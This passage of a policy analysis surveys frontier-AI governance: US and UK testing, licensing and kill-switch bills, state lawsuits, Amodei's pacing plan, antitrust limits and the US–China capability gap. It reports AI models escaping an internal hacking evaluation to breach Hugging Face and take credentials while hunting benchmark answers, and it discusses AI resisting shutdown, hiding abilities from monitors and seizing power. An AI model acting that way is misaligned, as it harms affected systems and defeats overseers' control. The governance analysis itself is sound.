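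The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part and supplied what officials asked for could release a model even if the tests went badly. Officials would use the results to help draft a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, which could recommend licences. They would also have to develop options, including nationalization, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

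An executive order from June 2026 relies on developers to share models with the government voluntarily. A developer that expects bad results can decline, so the government may learn most about the companies it is least worried about. Compulsory testing avoids this problem among American companies but is hard to enforce against foreign ones. S. 2938's testing programme would cover anyone who releases an advanced system for use in American commerce, but a Chinese company could post a model's weights online without US permission, while an American company would have to go through the programme first. The programme would also keep copies of valuable models in one place, and foreign spies would try to steal them.

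### Licensing

A licence goes further than a test because an official can refuse it. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers but not the developers. To develop or run a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement of its ownership and contacts and pay a fee, but the government could not reject a proper filing. The penalty for not filing would be only $10,000 a day.

Real licensing appears mainly in proposals that also restrict research, such as the department that Sanders and Casar want to create. According to Crowell & Moring, Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist and punish employees who deploy unauthorized systems. The federal board Posner proposed would have been an early licensing authority.

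Refusing a licence stops a project just as a ban would, so the backfire argument applies more strongly to licensing than to a disclosure rule. A regulator that took two years to decide each application would in effect impose a pause. Licensing also favours companies with many lawyers, and a new regulator might depend on those companies for its experts.

But a licensing authority can choose whom to stop. In the earlier example of three racing teams, removing the leader made a disaster far more likely, while removing the second team made it less likely. A regulator that denied licenses only to careless developers could lower the risk without taking away a careful company's lead. However, it would have to identify the careless companies even as they tried to look careful.

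### Shutdown powers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. Moran argued in Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that AI should keep advancing while people remain able to control it. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the Democratic leadership in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

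The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to keep the ability to stop the system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts, and would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". That means any of the following outside structured testing:

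- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that no developer or operator intended

After an incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order anything from account suspensions to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

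The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue orders before any harm occurred, if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could halt a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable each time the Secretary made a new finding. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models that learned largely from its outputs. People who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years. But such orders would become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

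In Britain, Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than 10 members of Parliament from several parties. The amendment defines superintelligence by its dangers, as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Shutting down a data centre would stop a stolen or downloaded model running there, even though the original developer could not switch it off. It would also cut off every other customer in the building, and it would not stop copies running abroad.

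Keeping a shutdown switch costs little, and the revenue threshold exempts small firms. Foreign customers are more likely than developers to leave, because a hospital or bank abroad might prefer a Chinese model to one that American officials could turn off. Ordering a leading company to stop could also help a less careful rival catch up, so the FRONTIER Act's time limits matter.

### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face breach?

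Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have applied to that breach. OpenAI was prompting models to attempt advanced hacking in an internal evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* adds that the models gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

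The main obstacle is the exclusion for testing, which Tom's Hardware and Fox News both conclude would probably exclude the breach. The government could counter that the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on the test it had given them.

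A second problem is that the bill may not cover the unreleased model. It applies to a company that sells "such technology" and earns $500 million from it. If a court applied that condition to each model separately, a model that no customer had used would fall outside the law. The unreleased model would be covered if selling one qualifying model brought all of a company's expensive models under the law.

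Even if both questions were decided against OpenAI, the bill would have helped only after the escape. The company would have had to report the breach within 15 days, and officials could have ordered it to suspend the models and preserve the evidence. A shutdown switch would not have helped until someone noticed the escape. Congress could fix the exclusion by limiting it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

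| Law or bill | Would OpenAI have had to report the breach? | Could an official have stopped the models? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Probably not, since no one was hurt, unless the models had deceived OpenAI to escape | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, within 72 hours, because loss of control counts without any injury | Yes, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| S. 2938 | No, though officials could have asked for information about the models | No |
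| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not |

The FRONTIER Act does best because it has no general exception for testing and explicitly covers internal use. But it does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might still have disputed that it had to report.

### Liability under existing law

State officials have acted without new laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI Following AI Security* announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI about the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta already had some leverage because OpenAI had made binding security commitments in return for approval of its corporate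 restructuring in 2025. In November 2026, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Other cases concern harm to ordinary users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports that the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University and failures to protect children. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

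Two bills would make it easier to sue over attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Crowell & Moring reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

Liability leaves developers free to choose their own precautions and makes them pay if those fail. It works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a $10 trillion disaster, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. A smaller company would have even less to lose. Foreign developers with no American assets could ignore a judgment, which would give them an advantage over domestic ones. Requiring insurance would help with moderate harms, but no insurer could cover human extinction.

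### Whether such rules only manage the race

Supporters of a ban object that all these measures let companies keep racing toward superintelligence. SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, and S. 2938 would let them release a model that had failed its tests. The Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown only after an incident. If MIRI is right that a dangerous model would behave well until it could seize power, tests and audits might not detect the danger, and a shutdown order after the first serious incident might come too late.

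Advocates of regulation can reply that their rules are easier to pass and would make stricter ones possible later. No government can enforce a ban without inspectors, incident reports and access to models, all of which the FRONTIER Act would begin to provide. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is revising the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. With those, officials might learn that a company was close to superintelligence in time to use the emergency power to stop it.

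The reply is convincing for dangers that give some warning, such as models that help people carry out cyberattacks. It is much weaker for a sudden loss of control, because officials would have to recognize the danger in time and be willing to halt a trillion-dollar company on uncertain evidence. The two approaches are compatible, since Congress could adopt reporting and audits now and still ban superintelligence. Khanna, for example, has co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill while preparing a separate one.

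### Whether federal law should replace state law

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the kind of law this clause targets. States could still enforce general consumer protection and criminal laws, as well as rules that protect children, so Florida's suit could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protection might also survive, since it falls outside the three areas.

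Supporters of a single federal law argue that developers should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Lieu has presented the industry with the same choice. Compliance costs would matter most to companies just large enough for the rules to cover them. But California's SB 53 already offers a way to reduce duplication. The state can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

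Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with a weak federal one, or override them and then fail to keep the federal law up to date. Congress has a poor record on AI legislation. Only one of the AI bills that the law firm Steptoe selected for its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) had become law by August 2026, and it dealt with sexual images published without consent.

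The FRONTIER Act would be stricter than SB 53 in most respects. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours rather than 15 days, and it adds audits, daily penalties and emergency orders. The main loss would be the states' freedom to go further, for example by lowering the compute threshold as training methods improved.

The dispute is now over whether federal law should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Lieu says he would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing and audit bill with a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published an outline in November that would override only weaker state laws, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not agreed to the changes, so Trahan may have to go ahead without him. A Democratic House could pass her version without Republican support, but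 the bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

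## The case for slowing or redirecting research by agreement and funding

Congress could take years to pass a law on frontier AI, and some people in the industry want developers to agree to slow down in the meantime. This would restrain developers more than disclosure rules do, but less than a pause or a ban. A related proposal would fund research on technologies that protect people from dangerous AI.

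On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei made the best-known case for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. In an earlier essay, he had called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going.

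Amodei gave two reasons for his new view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast.

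Amodei also wrote that developers would use the extra time to study their models' risks. The models of 2023, he wrote, were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks another year or two of this research, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger.

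### Amodei's three steps

First, each frontier developer would admit a permanent team of evaluators from an organisation such as METR. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. The later steps depend on this one, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can be sure its rivals are doing the same.

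Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements might be illegal.

Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes four that Amodei suggested, from the easiest to the hardest:

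1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons
2. tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly run by a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving itself.

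Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to stop Chinese companies from cheaply copying American models. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. China may see this as a demand for restraint from a rival that is trying to pull ahead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments have taken one small step, however. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

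### Endorsements and objections

Three rival chief executives backed the September essay within days, but they endorsed different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He accepted that safety measures would slow progress and said that this was worth it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. He linked it to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

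Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports. Withholding a model would do little about the dangers that worried Amodei, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

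Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the rules for everyone. Trump rejected a slowdown, called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins".

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose great benefits, and developers can build AI safely. China's participation would largely remove the first reason but not the other two. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes developers can build AI safely.

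### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to working with embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has started. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. Six weeks is still a meaningful delay, because at the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can finish grows by about 30% in that time.

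Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and is moving more than 100 others. It is testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may use the model for safety and security work, but not to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

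The effect of such a rule depends on how often new generations of models appear. If a developer produces one every four months, a 14-day wait would slow progress by at most 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

The industry as a whole shows little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

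### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

American antitrust law may forbid the kind of agreement that would work best, one in which competing labs delay new AI models. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the deal without considering any justification. An agreement to delay new models looks much like a deal to limit output.

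Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that the law assumes competition produces better results. Companies that lost such a case might have to pay three times the damages they caused.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk, but its rivals can carry on. A formal pact is the riskiest choice. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses. But the features that make a pact effective, such as inspections and consequences for breaking it, would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

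Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

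Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Federal guidance from 2014 says that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the guidance does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can probably discuss how to stop an AI agent from escaping, but they probably can't agree to delay training their next models by six months.

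A law could remove the problem, because companies that obey it are not conspiring. Amodei wrote in September that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to pace them, since it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. His proposed waiting period would write part of the second step of his plan into law.

### Investors and suspicions about motive

Anthropic went public in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. This is weak evidence that investors will tolerate pacing, because the same essay also said Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, which pushed down the shares of companies such as Salesforce and Adobe. A longer delay that let Google take Anthropic's customers would be a harder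 test.

OpenAI has put off its share offering until at least 2027 while it works on safety. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that self-restraint will survive commercial pressure, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

Other critics suspect that pacing would benefit the company proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei wants to help set. Il Foglio argues that a burden a company accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the independence of the evaluators. METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm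 Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The suspicion fits some parts of the plan better than others. An agreed limit on everyone's progress would tend to keep the current leaders in front. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow the leader most and give followers time to catch up. Amodei also wants his proposed law to exempt smaller companies, although the exemption would not help a start-up about to reach the frontier.

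### An agreement that anyone can leave

Anthropic can drop its new measures at any time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. An embedded evaluator could reveal a broken promise but could not punish the company.

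The accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September has the same weakness. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes the four layers of checks that each company promised:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking
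- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the others' reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that these steps might later become law. But the accord doesn't limit the pace of development, require any level of safety or set a penalty. The Cato Institute complains in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord leaves unclear when the government may intervene. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Several leaders who attended did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*.

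Trump called the accord "morally binding", and no one can enforce it directly in court. Cato notes that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise, since the agency polices deceptive business practices. A company could probably avoid punishment by withdrawing openly before it changed its conduct.

### Paying for safety research

Unlike pacing, which changes how fast AI improves, redirection changes which technologies arrive first. In 2002, Bostrom argued that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger, which he called differential technological development. The order can matter even if every possible technology will eventually exist. For example, banks and hospitals would be safer if software that repairs security flaws became common before software that exploits them.

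Speeding up protection requires no restriction on research. McGinnis argued in 2010 that the US government should fund safe AI instead of forbidding AI. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. He wanted the programme to start small and expand if it worked. Funding fitted his view that rivals would ignore a ban, since a grant gives scientists a reason to stay and publish their work.

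Public spending is still small. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages 20 times as much per year. At the rental prices used earlier, $10 million would pay for about 7% of a training run of 10^26 operations. Britain has spent more. In 2023 it announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

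Governments could also fund tools for slowing AI later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from frontier developers' employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, support such preparations as long as they would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated. Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, believes that slowing AI could deprive society of new cures and other benefits, so it wants the option ready before anyone decides to use it.

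### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, which they hoped would help AI pursue what people wanted. The method later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race. McGinnis's programme would have had such effects by design, since its panels would have favoured projects that advanced AI.

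Supporters can reply that safety research only has to speed up protection more than it speeds up danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need six years to learn how to control superintelligence and developers need four years to build it. Doubling the speed of safety research would cut the six years to three. If the results also made development 25% faster, developers would need 3.2 years, and researchers would learn how to control superintelligence before it was built. If the results made development 50% faster, superintelligence would arrive in about 2.7 years, before anyone could control it. In this example, funding safety research succeeds only if it speeds up development by less than a third.

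No one can measure these effects precisely, but funders can choose work that is unlikely to help developers much, such as protecting model weights from theft or detecting cyberattacks. They can also hire people away from capability research, much as Anthropic reassigned people within its own staff, which slows that research and speeds up safety work. Anthropic's waiting period shows how hard it can be to separate the two. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research but could also make the model better at building its successor.

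### Whether pacing would backfire too

The backfire argument also applies to pacing, which slows the developers who agree to it and leaves the others free to catch up. Amodei largely accepts this. He opposes a unilateral American slowdown if Chinese companies can keep advancing, and estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If Chinese companies did not slow down, a six-week delay by the leader would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size.

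A single delay of that length would not eliminate the American lead, but repeated delays could. If every new generation were delayed by the full 60 to 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations, and a 12-month lead after four to six. Export controls might widen the lead in the meantime. Mowshowitz also doubts that Chinese developers would advance the frontier much further after catching up. Unlike a ban, a waiting period would let officials watch the lead shrink and shorten the wait before the lead disappeared.

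Amodei's plan can therefore work for a while without China. In the racing model described earlier, the strongest team can use its whole lead for precautions without falling behind, and pacing would use part of the American lead in the same way. The danger is greater at home because, according to Amodei, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A careful company that slowed alone could soon fall behind a careless one, which is a reason to bind all American developers by law.

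The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the weaker player sprints to catch up. The weaker player stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. If that is right, showing Chinese officials what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more to bring about an agreement than further export controls would. Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing such data.

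Funding safety research largely avoids the backfire argument, since it need not slow any developer and even rivals can use the published results. But developers have to want to use them. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated will adopt a safety method that makes its model more useful, but has little reason to adopt one that slows development.

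## Would development move to less cautious developers?

Whether an American ban would backfire depends on who else could build superintelligence, how careful they are, and whether American researchers, money and chips would move to them. Researchers have measured the gap in capabilities between developers fairly well. They know much less about how careful each developer is, and no one has seen how people and investors respond to a ban on frontier AI.

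### How far behind the followers are

If development moved, it would most likely move to Chinese companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the failure of any one Chinese company would not remove the competition. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (Zhipu) have all released models that challenge American rivals, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones also roughly compares China with the United States.

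Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by looking up when a leader first reached the follower's best score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025. In a separate comparison, it found that the best open-weight models of 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

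*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no open-weight developer released a better model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

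Open-weight models tend to be further behind in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3. Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap.

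| Follower | Leader | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | American models | Broad index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Closed models | Broad index | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Closed models | Broad index | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | Closed models | Broad index | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
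| Open-weight models | Closed models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

News reports often give the gap between Chinese and US models as a percentage, which is a poor guide to how far behind one side is in time, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every strong model. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* compares a DeepSeek model that scored 81.1 on one benchmark with an Anthropic model that scored 83.4. The gap was 28% on a different index in late November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

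Sources also differ on whether the gap is closing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a calculation by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, that the length of tasks open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would soon overtake closed ones. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, its data stop at 1 September, and METR's later figure for public models was a doubling every 3.6 months.

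All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. American developers hold back some of their strongest systems, so their real lead is probably longer than the public one. If they held back more, their public lead could shrink while their real lead grew.

### What the followers get from the leader

Chinese developers have progressed about as fast as American ones for years, staying roughly the same distance behind. They might slow down without American developers to follow, because they depend on American companies for chips, training data and ideas.

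The dependence on chips is the easiest to measure. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the AI safety careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI compute and produces about 50 times as much each year. American chips will still supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

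An American ban on frontier development would not by itself stop Chinese developers from getting compute, and without strict export controls it could leave them with more than they have now. American companies currently want more chips than they can get, so chipmakers can sell at home any chips they don't sell to China. If a ban stopped the largest training runs in the United States, chipmakers would lose some of their best customers and have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. Owners of data centres in Asia would also have spare capacity to rent to Chinese developers.

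Followers also copy the leader's models through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. 80,000 Hours reports that, according to Anthropic, Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Based on compute alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones, but they are about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap between Chinese and American models, an effect similar to having four times as many chips.

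Other estimates of how much distillation helps are more cautious. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Small models cannot learn everything a large one can do, and a developer still has to train its model by trial and error. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan said that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and cited published innovations that American researchers recognize.

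The effect of an American halt on distillation depends on how Congress writes the law. A pause on training would leave existing models on sale, so Chinese developers could keep copying them until they caught up. Copying would not take them much further, because there would be no newer American model to imitate. A ban on possessing or deploying models with precursor traits, like the one in the September bill, would take many existing models off the market and end the copying sooner.

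Developers can copy a rival's ideas even without access to its model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed in 2024 that a model could improve by reasoning at length before it answered, several other developers did the same within months. Epoch AI adds that transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, which had plenty of compute for experiments. If those companies stopped, their rivals would have to test new ideas themselves, including the ones that fail.

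This partly supports Joy's argument that a leader's restraint can slow everyone. The argument is weaker for AI than for biological weapons, because Chinese developers publish useful methods of their own, and American companies have borrowed from them. Automated research may also reduce the need for a leader. In a few months, Chinese developers will probably have models as capable as those that now speed up work at Anthropic. They will have fewer chips to run them on, but they could use the models to search for new methods without an American example to follow.

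### Whether the successors would be less cautious

Opponents of a ban usually assume that Chinese developers take more risks than American ones. Published safety practice supports this only for the best American companies. In the December 2025 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The panel put xAI and Meta in the D range, along with the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The difference between Anthropic and Meta was therefore much larger than the difference between Meta and DeepSeek. The grades depend partly on what companies choose to publish, and a company can write a good policy and ignore it.

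OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest grade, a C+, but in 2026 models from both companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, so these incidents do not show that American models behave worse.

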